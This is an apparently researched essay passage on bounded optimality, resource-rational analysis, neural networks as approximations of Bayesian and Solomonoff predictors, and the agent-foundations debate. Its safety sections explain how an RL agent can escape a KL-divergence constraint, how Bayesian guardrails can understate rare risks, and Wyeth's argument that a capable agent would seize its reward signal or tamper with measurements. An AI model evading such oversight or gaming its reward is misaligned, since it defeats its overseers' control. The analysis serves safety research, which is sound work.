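Resource-rational analysis applies a similar idea to people. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths are among its main proponents, and the philosopher Thomas Icard has developed a related approach. They look for the mental procedure $h$ with the best balance between the expected utility of its decisions and its cost,

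$$h^{*}=\arg\max_{h}\big(\mathbb E[u(h)]-\text{cost}(h)\big)$$

and then compare it with what people do. The result can make an apparent mistake look reasonable. For example, people give too much weight to extreme events that come to mind easily, and *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* suggests that this may be a rational use of limited time. Someone who imagines only three outcomes, drawn at their true frequencies, will miss a one-in-a-thousand disaster 99.7% of the time.

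Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, asked how many samples an agent should take before it decides. Their agent chooses between two actions, one of which is right with posterior probability $p$, where $p$ is above 1/2. It draws samples from the posterior and takes a majority vote. If $q$ is the probability that the vote favors the likelier action, the agent is right with probability

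$$qp+(1-q)(1-p)$$

With $p=0.7$ and a single sample, $q$ is also 0.7, so the agent is right with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. With three samples, $q$ is 0.784 and accuracy is 0.614. Exact inference always picks the likelier action, so its accuracy is 0.70. Now suppose acting takes 1 unit of time and each sample takes 0.1.

| Samples | Accuracy | Time per decision | Correct choices per unit of time |
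|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 1.1 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 1.3 | 0.472 |
| 5 | 0.635 | 1.5 | 0.423 |

One sample is best, even though it makes the agent choose the less likely action 30% of the time. Exact inference would do better only if it took less than about 0.33 units, roughly the time of three samples. Three samples would do better than one only if each sample took less than about 0.03 units.

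The conclusion depends on the penalty for a mistake. If each wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, one sample earns 0.145 per unit of time, three earn 0.175 and five earn 0.180, so five are best. Vul and colleagues find that one sample is still best with these payoffs whenever acting takes less time than ten samples, but they average over all values of $p$ from 0.5 to 1. Extra samples help most when $p$ is around 0.7. They make little difference near 0.5, where even the better choice is right only slightly more than half the time, or near 1, where one sample is nearly always right.

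Some evidence suggests that people decide this way. In a classification experiment with more than 100 participants, the average answers matched a Bayesian model that weighed all possible rules, but each person seemed to use only one or a few rules. Vul and colleagues reanalyzed 25 studies in which people repeatedly predicted which of two outcomes would occur. People seemed to use more samples when more money was at stake (correlation 0.61). This evidence is indirect because the number of samples is inferred from people's choices, and the studies also differed in ways other than the stakes.

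The calculation assumes that the agent can draw each correct sample from its posterior with a fixed amount of computation. Drawing even one such sample can be intractable, as the hardness results for Bayesian networks show.

### Deciding how to decide

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage observed that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for such costs without paradox. The difficulty is a regress. If finding the best action is too hard for an agent, finding the best method for choosing actions may be too hard as well, and so may finding the best way to choose that method.

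*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) describes an agent who can take $100 or gamble on a 500-digit number. The gamble pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 otherwise, and the agent thinks these outcomes are equally likely. Testing the number first would raise its expected winnings to $150, but it thinks the test will cost $10 with probability 0.8 and $300 with probability 0.2. The expected cost is $68, so testing immediately is worth only $82, and taking the $100 seems better. But if a $5 manual reveals the cost of the test in advance, buying the manual and testing only when the test is cheap is worth $127. The best choice changes when the agent considers another level of deliberation, and the agent might be unsure about the manual too.

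Lipman's solution is to put every level into one model. He starts with the actions and adds all procedures for choosing among them. He then adds the agent's uncertainty about those procedures, all procedures for reducing that uncertainty, and so on. Even infinitely many numbered levels may not be enough, because a procedure that uses one computation from every level belongs to none of them. But if the construction continues beyond these levels, it eventually reaches a stage where the model already contains every way of reducing the uncertainty it describes. The proof requires a limit on how much one computation can reveal.

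The agent doesn't have to go through these levels itself. It takes the option that looks best to it, which may be to stop thinking. Lipman's result shows that the idea of an optimal decision procedure is consistent. But the procedure is optimal only given how the agent perceives its options, and those perceptions may be completely wrong, so the result doesn't guarantee any particular reward.

Bounded optimality avoids the regress inside the machine, because the machine just runs its program. The designer still has to decide when to stop looking for a better program. This may matter less, because the designer searches only once, while a sorter that handles six letters a minute all year uses the result about three million times. But spreading the search over many letters doesn't by itself establish that the designer stopped at the right point. Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to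 decide* describes the philosophical problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop at some finite level, as people do every day.

*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* connects the regress with cases in which good deliberation seems to lead to an irrational act, and reviews two kinds of reply. One weakens the standards of rationality, while the other judges behavior by the process that produced it. On the second view, the agent that takes one sample can be rational even when it picks the less likely action. Bounded optimality similarly evaluates the whole program and doesn't require each choice to be the best.

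### The search for the best program

Finding the best program can itself be intractable. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) treat the search for a resource-rational design as a computational problem. Given a list of situations, a score for each possible response and a class of designs that use different amounts of resources, the task is to find a design that reaches a required average score within a resource limit. They prove that this is NP-hard. Finding a set of simple rules that only has to be good enough is also NP-hard, so satisficing doesn't avoid the problem. By contrast, a perfect expected-utility maximizer is easy to design, because a short program can compare every option, but it is intractable to run.

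Lieder and Griffiths reply that people "never have to directly solve the constrained optimization problem", because evolution has already solved it for most decisions. Rich and colleagues answer that evolution is a random search, which is subject to the same limits as other computation. If they are right, appealing to evolution only moves the hard problem from the individual to the species.

Another reply is that people behave as if they had performed the ideal calculation. Wright and van Rooij examine five interpretations of this claim in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* and conclude that none avoids the problem. van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) also reject the idea that heuristics explain how people compute an intractable function. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, they recommend changing the theory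 of what people compute instead.

These hardness results concern the worst case, and some design problems are easy. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best sequence of $n$ procedures in time of order $n^2$ for uniformly distributed deadlines that extend beyond the total running time. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" enough to present mostly solvable tasks, though they say this is not yet an explanation. Anyone who claims that a person or animal is bounded-optimal still has to explain how evolution or learning could have found that design.

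### Other machines and other environments

A bounded-optimal program may do badly outside the environment it was designed for. In the mail-sorting example, running only the medium procedure and running the fast one before it are both optimal for the original environment, so bounded optimality gives the designer no reason to prefer the second, safer program. But if the signal instead comes at a random moment in the first 4 seconds, the medium procedure never finishes. A sorter that runs only that procedure then has a quality of zero, while one that runs the fast procedure first still averages 0.1.

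Bounded optimality also still requires choosing a prior. The designer's probabilities for different environments replace the agent's prior, and if they leave out the true environment, the guarantee doesn't apply. Oesterheld and colleagues' bounded inductive agents don't need these probabilities, but they may take extremely long to learn. A bounded-optimal program is guaranteed only the best average performance over the designer's environments, whereas context tree weighting has a regret bound that holds on every sequence.

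Bounded optimality does not guarantee coherence either, because Russell and Subramanian judge an agent by what it does, and a bounded-optimal program need not contain degrees of belief at all. However, if the set of programs is finite, at least one program on the machine meets the standard exactly, and no other has a higher expected utility. Russell and Subramanian speculate that asymptotically optimal designs would remain suitable across moderate changes in speed and memory, as long as the machine is neither too small nor too powerful.

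### When every player pays for computation

The guarantee that a best program exists applies to one agent in a fixed environment. If the environment contains other agents who are also choosing their own best programs, there may be no stable outcome. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, study games in which computation can reduce a player's payoff. An earlier version, *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, which has no stable outcome when randomizing reduces a player's payoff.

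Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the winner gains 1, the loser loses 1, and using a program that chooses at random instead of one that always makes the same move lowers a player's payoff by 0.01. Against any given strategy, some fixed move earns at least as much on average as randomizing and avoids the 0.01 reduction, so no player randomizes in equilibrium. But if one player always plays rock, the other should always play paper, and the first should then switch to scissors. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. Nash's existence proof doesn't apply because it assumes that players can randomize without lowering their payoffs.

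An approximate guarantee can survive. If both players choose each move with probability 1/3, neither can gain more than 0.01 by switching programs, so they are in an ε-equilibrium, with ε equal to the penalty for randomizing. Halpern and Pass also give conditions under which exact equilibria exist, and say in the earlier version that many computational games of interest have one.

Limits on computation can also support cooperation. When perfectly rational players know how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play, they defect throughout. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on. But a player has to keep count to defect only in the last round. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting in the last round against a player who copies its opponent's previous move gains 1 unit. If keeping count reduces the player's payoff by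 more than that, it does better to cooperate to the end. Halpern and Pass use this effect of computation on payoffs to explain how people actually play the game. Russell and Subramanian cite a related theorem by Abraham Neyman for players with limited memory. If the number of internal states each player can have is less than exponential in the number of rounds, the game has an equilibrium in which the players essentially cooperate.

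## Trained neural networks as approximations of ideal agents

Bounded optimality does not specify how to find the best program for a machine. Designers of current AI systems mostly leave this search to training. They choose a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights, and a training procedure changes the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors. On sequences from randomly drawn sources, the Bayesian mixture makes the predictions with the lowest possible average loss.

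### Why training for prediction leads to the mixture

The device in the earlier example either always prints 1 or tosses a fair coin for each symbol. Suppose a designer trains a network on 1,600 sequences, half from each kind of device. All 800 sequences from the first kind begin with 111, and so do about 100 of the other 800. Of these 900 sequences, about 850 continue with another 1. A network that has learned this frequency predicts a 1 after 111 with probability 850/900, or 17/18. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because the frequencies in the training data reflect how probable each hypothesis is.

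The same holds for any set of sources. If $\xi$ is the mixture and $\rho$ is the network, the network's average logarithmic loss on sequences of $n$ symbols is

$$H(\xi_{1:n})+\mathrm{KL}(\xi_{1:n},\rho_{1:n})$$

The first term is the unavoidable uncertainty in the data, and the second is the gap between the network and the mixture, which is zero only if they agree. Researchers call this kind of training meta-learning because the network learns how to learn about a new source. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a source only through the symbols it has received so far.

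The argument assumes that the network has enough capacity to represent the mixture's predictions, that training finds the right weights, and that there are enough data. Li and Teng bound the effect of falling short on each. They developed and drafted their proofs with AI tools and then checked them. For any fixed margin, more training sequences make the gap less likely to exceed the combined error from limited capacity and imperfect training by more than that margin. The constants in this bound depend on the sources and the sequence length, so it gives no figure for a real network.

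Rare events are a particular problem. An event that occurs in one sequence in a million has about a 90% chance of being missing from a training set of 100,000 sequences. If the network gives that event a probability of zero, the gap is infinite.

The test tasks also have to resemble the training tasks. Suppose a family of tasks makes up one millionth of the training mixture and the gap is 0.01 bit. Li and Teng's bound on the network's extra squared error on that family, compared with a mixture of those tasks alone, is about 7,600. If the designer raises the family's share to 1% and again trains to a gap of 0.01 bit, the bound falls to about 9. The extra error on the other tasks is still small, at most about 0.03. This supports adding examples of rare but important tasks, as long as the designer knows which tasks those are.

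### Networks that match a known ideal

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to solve exactly. In ten of them, a network had to predict 20 random observations in a row, such as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were bandit problems with two arms and 20 rounds. Each episode had a new bias or new arms, drawn from a fixed prior.

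They trained ten LSTMs, networks that carry a memory from one step to the next, for each task. They compared the networks with the exact Bayesian solution over 500 episodes, measuring the divergence between the predictions or, for bandits, the difference in reward. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the ideal. In the bandit problems, training therefore also produced nearly optimal exploration, though no choice in these problems does permanent damage.

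Mikulik and colleagues also examined how the networks reached their answers. An exact Bayesian agent only has to count heads and tails, so it is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads. With a uniform prior, it then gives another head a probability of 3/5. To compare the networks with this agent, the researchers trained further networks to translate the internal states of one into those of the other.

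Translating a network's state into the Bayesian agent's state preserved the outputs well. The reverse translation often didn't, probably because the network's state also records the order of the tosses, so several network states correspond to the same pair of counts. This extra information is harmless here. But in the bandit problems, even untrained networks had states that resembled the Bayesian agent's, so the similarity of behavior is stronger evidence than the similarity of states.

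The result depended on the network's capacity. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced its memory with a short window of recent steps, performance fell sharply. They say more study is needed of what training produces when the ideal solution is out of reach, as it usually is outside such small tasks.

### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues applied the method to Solomonoff's ideal. In principle, it is easy to sample from the Solomonoff prior by feeding random bits to a universal machine and recording its output. Since some programs never stop, they limited program length, the number of steps and output length. A network trained on enough of this data approaches the mixture over the programs within those limits, which can grow during training. This result requires assumptions about capacity and learning that they call "unrealistic".

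Most random programs print nothing interesting, so Grau-Moya and colleagues drew programs from a different distribution, which raised the share of interesting ones by a factor of 137. They proved that the ideal mixture remains universal under mild conditions. However, the network learns a different universal mixture, which can matter for an approximation. If two machines can imitate each other with ten extra bits, Li and Teng's bound multiplies the network's gap by up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, when the test sources follow the other machine's prior.

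The clearest result is for sources with limited memory, where context tree weighting computes the exact mixture by averaging over an enormous number of suffix trees. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences from random suffix trees and tested them on 6,000 new sequences of 256 symbols, with trees up to 24 levels deep. The largest LSTMs and the largest transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learned from examples alone to match the exact method's predictions.

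The evidence is less direct for data from the universal machine. Larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on these data also did well on other tasks, which suggests they learned generally useful patterns. Computing the exact mixture for comparison would require running a number of programs that grows exponentially with their maximum length, so these results can't show how close the networks came to it. Putnam's argument still applies, because a trained network is computable.

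*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes a more ambitious ideal for this kind of training, one that also maintains a prior over universal priors. This ideal is just as incomputable as Solomonoff's.

### Are language models Bayesian?

A large language model can improve at a task after reading a few examples in its prompt, although its weights don't change. Many researchers have suggested that this ability, called in-context learning, is approximate Bayesian inference about which task the examples come from. Nobody can compute the exact Bayesian predictions for internet text, so researchers have to test models for properties that a Bayesian predictor should have.

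*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the martingale property. If a predictor treats the order of the data as uninformative, its current prediction must equal the average of its possible predictions after the next observation, weighted by the probability it gives each observation. For example, an agent that starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and sees one head gives the next head a probability of 2/3. Its prediction would then be 3/4 after a second head or 1/2 after a tail, and the average is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. A predictor that would instead move to 0.85 or 0.4 violates the property because the average is 0.7, which means it expects its own probability of heads to rise.

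Falck, Wang and Holmes found violations of this property in three experiments. They also found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires, and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

This conclusion depends on which Bayesian predictor the models are compared with. Order matters in most text, so an exact mixture over internet text would give some weight to sources with streaks or trends and could violate the property even on coin tosses. The experiments are good evidence that the models don't learn like a statistician who knows that the observations are independent. They don't rule out every mixture, since any rule that assigns probabilities to whole sequences is itself a mixture with one member. Sterkenburg notes that critics have called Bayesianism empty because one can reconstruct any conclusion afterwards as the result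 of a Bayesian inference. The claim that a model is Bayesian can be tested only once someone specifies the hypotheses and the prior.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of tosses from biased coins and compared the models' predictions with Bayesian updating. The models often started from a poor prior, but they broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, and most of the remaining error came from the prior.

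Paleka and colleagues (2025) tested coherence across separate questions in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and measured how much a trader could earn from contradictions between the answers, much as in a Dutch book. The models' answers were not fully consistent, and the more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores.

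A model can update well within one prompt and still contradict itself across two, because training for prediction doesn't require its answers to different prompts to be consistent. Even a perfect predictor of human text would give incoherent answers, since people do. If people typically write "60%" in reply to both a question and its opposite, a perfect predictor gives that reply a high probability in both cases. Incoherent answers are therefore weak evidence about how close a model is to the mixture over its training data, but strong evidence against treating its stated probabilities as those of an ideal agent. These tests used models much less capable than those of late 2026, so the sizes of the errors may have changed.

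### What the link to Solomonoff proves

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, by Jun Wan and Lingrui Mei, presents proofs that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior and that the model's predictions approximate those of Solomonoff induction. This is a stronger claim than any of the tests above could support.

The construction uses the model to compress a text $x$. A text to which the model gives high probability has a short code, and a program can recover $x$ from this code and then let the model continue it. Different random seeds $s$ give different continuations. Adding up the usual weights for all these programs $f(x,s)$ gives

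$$\overline M(x)=\sum_{s=1}^{\infty}2^{-\ell(f(x,s))}$$

This sum can't exceed the Solomonoff prior $M(x)$ because it includes only some of the programs that print $x$. Better training shortens the code, which raises $\overline M(x)$ towards $M(x)$.

$\overline M(x)$ can increase and still remain far below its upper limit, the Solomonoff prior $M(x)$. Wan and Mei give no bound on the gap, and their own estimate of the code's length implies that it is large. The code needs about two extra bits per symbol, so after $t$ symbols $\overline M(x)$ is smaller than the model's own probability for $x$ by a factor of at least $4^t$, or about a million after ten symbols. By dominance, $M(x)$ never falls below a fixed fraction of the model's probability, so the ratio of $\overline M$ to $M$ goes to zero as the text grows. A more efficient code would slow this decline.

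The proof also leaves the model's weights out of the program's length by building them into the universal machine. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each would otherwise add 112 billion bits to every program. The theorem's Solomonoff prior is therefore that of a machine designed around the trained model. Because the machine can be chosen so freely, the theorem does little to distinguish a good model from a bad one.

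The second theorem states that $\overline M$ makes the same predictions as the language model, up to a factor that is the same for every next symbol. This is unsurprising, since $\overline M$ is built from the model's probabilities. The further claim that $\overline M$ approximates the true Solomonoff predictions is an assumption. Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to $M$ because $M$ dominates all computable sources. The argument does not show that the language model also dominates them, so it gives no guarantee for a real model.

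Wan and Mei also used the theory to suggest which examples to put in a prompt. In all 12 comparisons, across four models and three classification tasks, accuracy was higher with examples on which the model was least confident of the right answer than with those on which it was most confident. The gain ranged from 0.1 to more than 13 percentage points. The advice may be useful, but it doesn't test the theorems, because many other theories of learning would also predict that difficult examples are more informative.

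Mingard and colleagues (2025), whose work Sterkenburg discusses, provide more specific evidence. They set a network's weights at random and found that it was far more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones, measuring simplicity by a standard compression method. This may help explain why networks generalize well. Sterkenburg cautions that the result identifies one particular preference for simplicity, and that the next step is to find out for which data this preference is appropriate. Calling the preference a stand-in for the universal prior doesn't show which data those are.

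### A safety guarantee for exact Bayesian predictors

Some proposals for safe AI rely on a property of the exact posterior. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true hypothesis $\mu$, and let $w_t$ be its posterior weight after $t$ observations. Since $w_t=w\,\mu(x)/\xi(x)$, the average of $1/w_t$ over data from the true source satisfies

$$\mathbb E_\mu\!\left[\frac1{w_t}\right]=\frac1w\,\mathbb E_\mu\!\left[\frac{\xi(x)}{\mu(x)}\right]\le\frac1w$$

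The probability that the posterior weight of the truth ever falls below $\delta w$ is therefore at most $\delta$. If the truth starts with weight $w = 2^{-10}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, there is at least a 99% chance that its weight never drops below about 0.00001.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of reasoning to bound the risk of an action. In a simple version, a guardrail blocks any action that has more than a 1% chance of causing harm under at least one hypothesis with a weight of 0.00001 or more. With 99% probability, the true hypothesis always keeps at least that weight, so no permitted action has a real chance of harm above 1%. The guarantee holds from the first action onwards, but it assumes that the hypothesis class contains the true hypothesis and that the designer knows a lower limit on that hypothesis's prior weight.

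*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers could ask it how likely an agent's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. Bengio and colleagues expect more computation to bring its neural networks closer to the true posterior, so the system should become more reliable as it grows.

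The exact posterior minimizes the training objective, which gives this expectation some support. But this doesn't establish that training will reach the minimum, or how much computation a given accuracy takes, and approximating a posterior is intractable in general. A small average error is also not enough for a guardrail, which depends on accurate estimates of very small probabilities. Suppose the exact probability that an action causes a disaster is five in a million, and a network estimates one in a million. This understates the risk by a factor of five but raises the expected logarithmic loss by only about 0.000006 bits, so training would do little to correct it.

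### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

Developers often train a language model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results. To keep it from finding harmful ways to earn reward, they penalize it for moving too far from the original model, which imitates human text. They usually measure this distance by KL divergence. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this constraint can be very weak if the original model is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

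The reason is dominance. Suppose the imitator has learned to predict a trusted person very well, and then something happens for the first time. One hypothesis in its mixture is that the person behaves normally until such an event and follows some simple policy $\pi$ from then on. If this hypothesis takes 50 more bits to describe than the hypothesis of normal behavior, its weight is about $2^{-50}$ times as large. The data can't have reduced this ratio, because the two hypotheses have made the same predictions so far.

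After the event, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-50}$ times the probability that $\pi$ gives it. An agent that follows $\pi$ diverges from the imitator by at most 50 bits in total, however long it continues. Over 10,000 actions this averages 0.005 bits per action, so a penalty on the divergence would be very small. If the real person would take each of these actions with probability only 0.001, the agent's divergence from the person would be about 100,000 bits. The agent can therefore behave in a way the person almost certainly never would while staying close to the imitator.

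This problem arises even for the exact mixture, so approximating the mixture better does not solve it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that systems at the time were too weak to show the failure in its exact theoretical form. They also fine-tuned a language model by reinforcement learning and found evidence that the result plausibly matters in practice.

The proposed alternative replaces the imitator's average with a pessimistic rule. For each action, the new imitator uses the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. If the trusted person's true policy is among the plausible hypotheses, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent that stays close to the imitator therefore also stays close to the person. In the example, the hypothesis of normal behavior would keep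 each suspect action at a probability of 0.001 or less, and the agent could no longer take 10,000 of them within a total of 50 bits.

Scientist AI does not rely on closeness to an imitator, so the theorem is not a direct objection to it. After an unprecedented event, its posterior would still contain many simple theories that the data can't distinguish. A guardrail based on whichever plausible theory assigns the highest probability to harm becomes stricter in this situation, whereas the KL constraint becomes more permissive. But some plausible theory may predict harm from almost anything the agent could do, and the guardrail would then block useful actions along with dangerous ones.

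## The dispute over what an unattainable ideal is for

The proposal for Scientist AI treats the exact posterior as a target that training can approach. Other researchers study ideal agents without expecting anyone to build one or even come close. They hope an ideal will clarify a problem or help them predict how very capable systems will behave. Critics doubt it can do either.

### Chess before and after Shannon

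In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. He correctly concluded that a person was hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in Charles Babbage's calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position.

Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess describes a method for perfect play that Poe had missed. A program lists every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of every possible game, and then works backwards. Suppose one reply to move A leads to a win for the program and another to a loss, while both replies to move B lead to a draw. The opponent would answer A with the reply that makes the program lose, so the program plays B. No computer can carry out this method, because with about 30 legal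 moves in each position, there are about $10^{118}$ ways to play 40 moves on each side.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *unbounded analysis*, argue from this history that researchers should first solve a problem for a computer with unlimited power. In their view, someone who can't do that, like Poe, doesn't yet understand what the problem requires. All three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

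Shannon's solution did give later programmers their tools. He then described programs that search a smaller tree and judge unfinished games by counting pieces. Alpha-beta pruning also saves work, without changing the result. Once the program has found that move B leads to a draw and that one reply to move A makes it lose, it can skip all other replies to A. Even so, it took 47 years for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match. The ideal program, which searches the whole tree, never loses from a position it could have drawn. Deep Blue only approximated that ideal, so it had no such guarantee, and it lost the first game of the match.

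Unlimited computation can also make a problem harder if the agent has to predict itself. In the earlier example of a gamble that pays only if the agent turns it down, no logically omniscient agent can exist, but a bounded inductive agent learns to take the sure payment.

### Problems that brute force does not solve

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares imagines a computer the size of Jupiter whose goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, and says nobody knows how to write its program. By contrast, a brute-force program that answers questions about pictures is easy to describe. Suppose an indestructible box presents pictures with questions and scores the answers. A bounded version of AIXI that treats every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box would learn to give the highest-scoring answers.

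The same method does not work for building an agent that makes diamonds. Each hypothesis predicts what the agent will observe, but no part of it is labeled as a carbon atom, so the agent can't count the diamonds in a predicted future. The labels would also have to keep their meaning when the agent revises its model of physics, for instance when it learns that atoms consist of smaller particles.

Soares stresses that the aim is not to run the resulting algorithms. Researchers use probability theory without trying to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner. The theory lets them check, for example, whether a system gives some hypothesis a prior probability of zero and so can never learn it.

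Soares and Fallenstein want this understanding mainly for safety. They cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm had to design an oscillator. The circuit it produced used tracks on the board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Tests on a simulated board without radio signals would have missed this. They argue that to trust a system outside its tests, people need to know exactly what problem it should solve and why it can be expected to solve it. Nobody can explain why a particular system works before it exists, but researchers can already define the problem. Soares and Fallenstein accept that practice has often come before theory, so the success of neural networks doesn't refute them. They limit their claim to applications in which mistakes can put lives at risk.

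Yudkowsky warns that a solution that assumes unlimited computation can leave out the difficult part of the problem. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to build a successor that shares its goals. The decision is trivial if the agent can simulate the successor exactly, but the agent must then be larger than the successor. This excludes the case of interest, in which the successor is at least as large as the agent. An author can also hide a difficulty in an undefined term, such as "the utility of everything the action does to the agent's own hardware". Yudkowsky's test is whether the author could write the program if given an impossibly large computer to run it.

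By this test, the research succeeded at least once. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists uncertainty about mathematics among the main problems, and the logical inductor, which addresses it, is a complete program, though far too slow to use. But passing the test is no evidence that a fast version will follow.

In *New paper* (2016), MIRI announced that it would spend about half of its research time on a new machine learning agenda. It later gave up much of its older work, apparently because progress on basic concepts was slow and its researchers expected systems based on language models to arrive first.

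### Ideals that a computer can approach

Yudkowsky allows unbounded solutions that no ordinary computer could run even with unlimited time, such as programs that consult a halting oracle. Leike and Hutter also ask how to solve, in theory, problems that seem hard even with infinite computation, such as driving a car or babysitting a nephew. But they require an ideal agent to be limit-computable, because otherwise it would be "useless to guide practical research".

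A proof can settle whether an ideal meets this requirement, but meeting it doesn't make an ideal useful. Shannon's perfect chess program meets it because the program would finish after a finite number of steps. An ideal that fails the requirement may still lead to useful work. AIXI inspired MC-AIXI-CTW five years before Leike and Hutter found a limit-computable version for an infinite future. However, MC-AIXI-CTW plans only a fixed number of cycles ahead, and for AIXI with a finite lifetime, epsilon-optimal choices are limit-computable. The example therefore doesn't show that the part of the ideal no computer can approach was useful.

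### Models of very capable agents

Cole Wyeth, who worked on the limit-computable strategies for games described earlier, uses ideals to predict what very capable agents would do, which doesn't require turning an ideal into a working program. He considers AIXI a reasonable model of an agent much more intelligent than anything it has to deal with. Since AIXI plans to maximize a reward signal, he concludes that it would probably take control of whatever produces the signal. For agents of similar ability that reason about one another, he prefers models with reflective oracles.

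Wyeth uses such models more to predict that a safety plan will fail than to show that it will work. He worries that a very capable agent optimizes its goal so hard that an almost correct goal isn't good enough. Suppose an agent chooses among 1,001 plans by a score that is accurate for 1,000 of them. The last plan is worthless but gets the highest score by tampering with the measurement. An agent that considers ten plans at random will find it only about 1% of the time, while an agent that considers all of them will always choose it. A designer's model of the agent can also be nearly right in this way, and a safety plan that works in the model may fail because the agent finds the case the model left out.

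One reply is that an agent that knows its goal is imperfect could use its intelligence to correct the goal as well as pursue it. Wyeth doubts that this alone solves the problem. The agent would have to correct the goal before the remaining errors did serious damage.

Using an ideal for prediction also requires real agents to act like it. As in the ε-equilibrium example, an agent can do nearly as well as an ideal while acting quite differently. The prediction about AIXI's reward signal depends on AIXI's prior. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI avoid every action that departs from a chosen policy, including tampering with its reward.

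Wyeth has also proposed three standards for judging whether a theory of intelligence is useful:

- Arbitrary choices in its definitions should make little difference. Turing machines, for example, compute the same functions whether their tape extends in one direction or two.
- An agent should be able to learn from experience whatever the theory leaves open.
- The theory should have a continuous version, so that designers can improve an agent through many small adjustments, as they do when they train a neural network.

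Wyeth thinks Solomonoff induction does well on all three, because data soon outweigh the choice of universal machine and training a network to predict text can serve as the continuous version. Neth showed that computable approximations may never agree, so this assessment is too generous for them. AIXI does worse because a bad choice of universal machine can do lasting harm. Wyeth sees no continuous version of logical induction. He also objects to bounded optimality, because the best program for one computer may not run on another.

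Wyeth later said that his standards had mixed up two purposes, modeling agents and building them. The third standard matters most for building, since a model can make good predictions even if nobody can train it. He also concedes that Markov decision processes have probably been far more useful in practice than AIXI, though they are a much less general theory, in which the current state contains everything relevant to the future. He suggests that researchers who want to build agents judge their success by whether mathematical work on decisions typically leads to a paper at a machine-learning conference five years later.

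### Momentum or fitness

The search for an ideal often assumes that agency has an exact theory. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named this assumption "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*. He contrasted momentum, which physicists can define with a short equation, with evolutionary fitness. Biologists rely on fitness just as much, but they have no such equation for it because it depends on an organism's whole body, its genes and its environment.

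Ngo suspected that intelligence is more like fitness. He didn't count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, for the same reason he didn't consider physics a simple description of biology. He also doubted that Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to people, or that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no apparent harm.

Ngo later described the main disagreement more narrowly, as being over how much we can learn about the systems we are worried about from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence. Asymptotic guarantees, such as those of logical inductors, partly support his doubt that we can learn much, because they do not constrain an agent's early behavior.

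In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair defends the search for an exact theory by comparing it to the theory of computation. He doubts that Alan Turing needed experiments to develop that theory, and its results hold whatever a computer is made of. Altair expects the same of a theory of agents and can't think of an experiment that would help him find it.

In a reply to Altair's essay, one commenter objects that computation may be a rare case of elegant mathematics that became useful, because people forget the mathematics that didn't. The commenter adds that researchers can test their ideas on humans and current AI models, and that a theory that doesn't apply to either may not apply to the first very capable systems. Another commenter responds that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that thought experiments such as Einstein's about simultaneity have contributed a large share of scientific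 progress. But physicists also tested Einstein's theory, so his example supports using thought to find concepts and experiments to decide which ones to keep.

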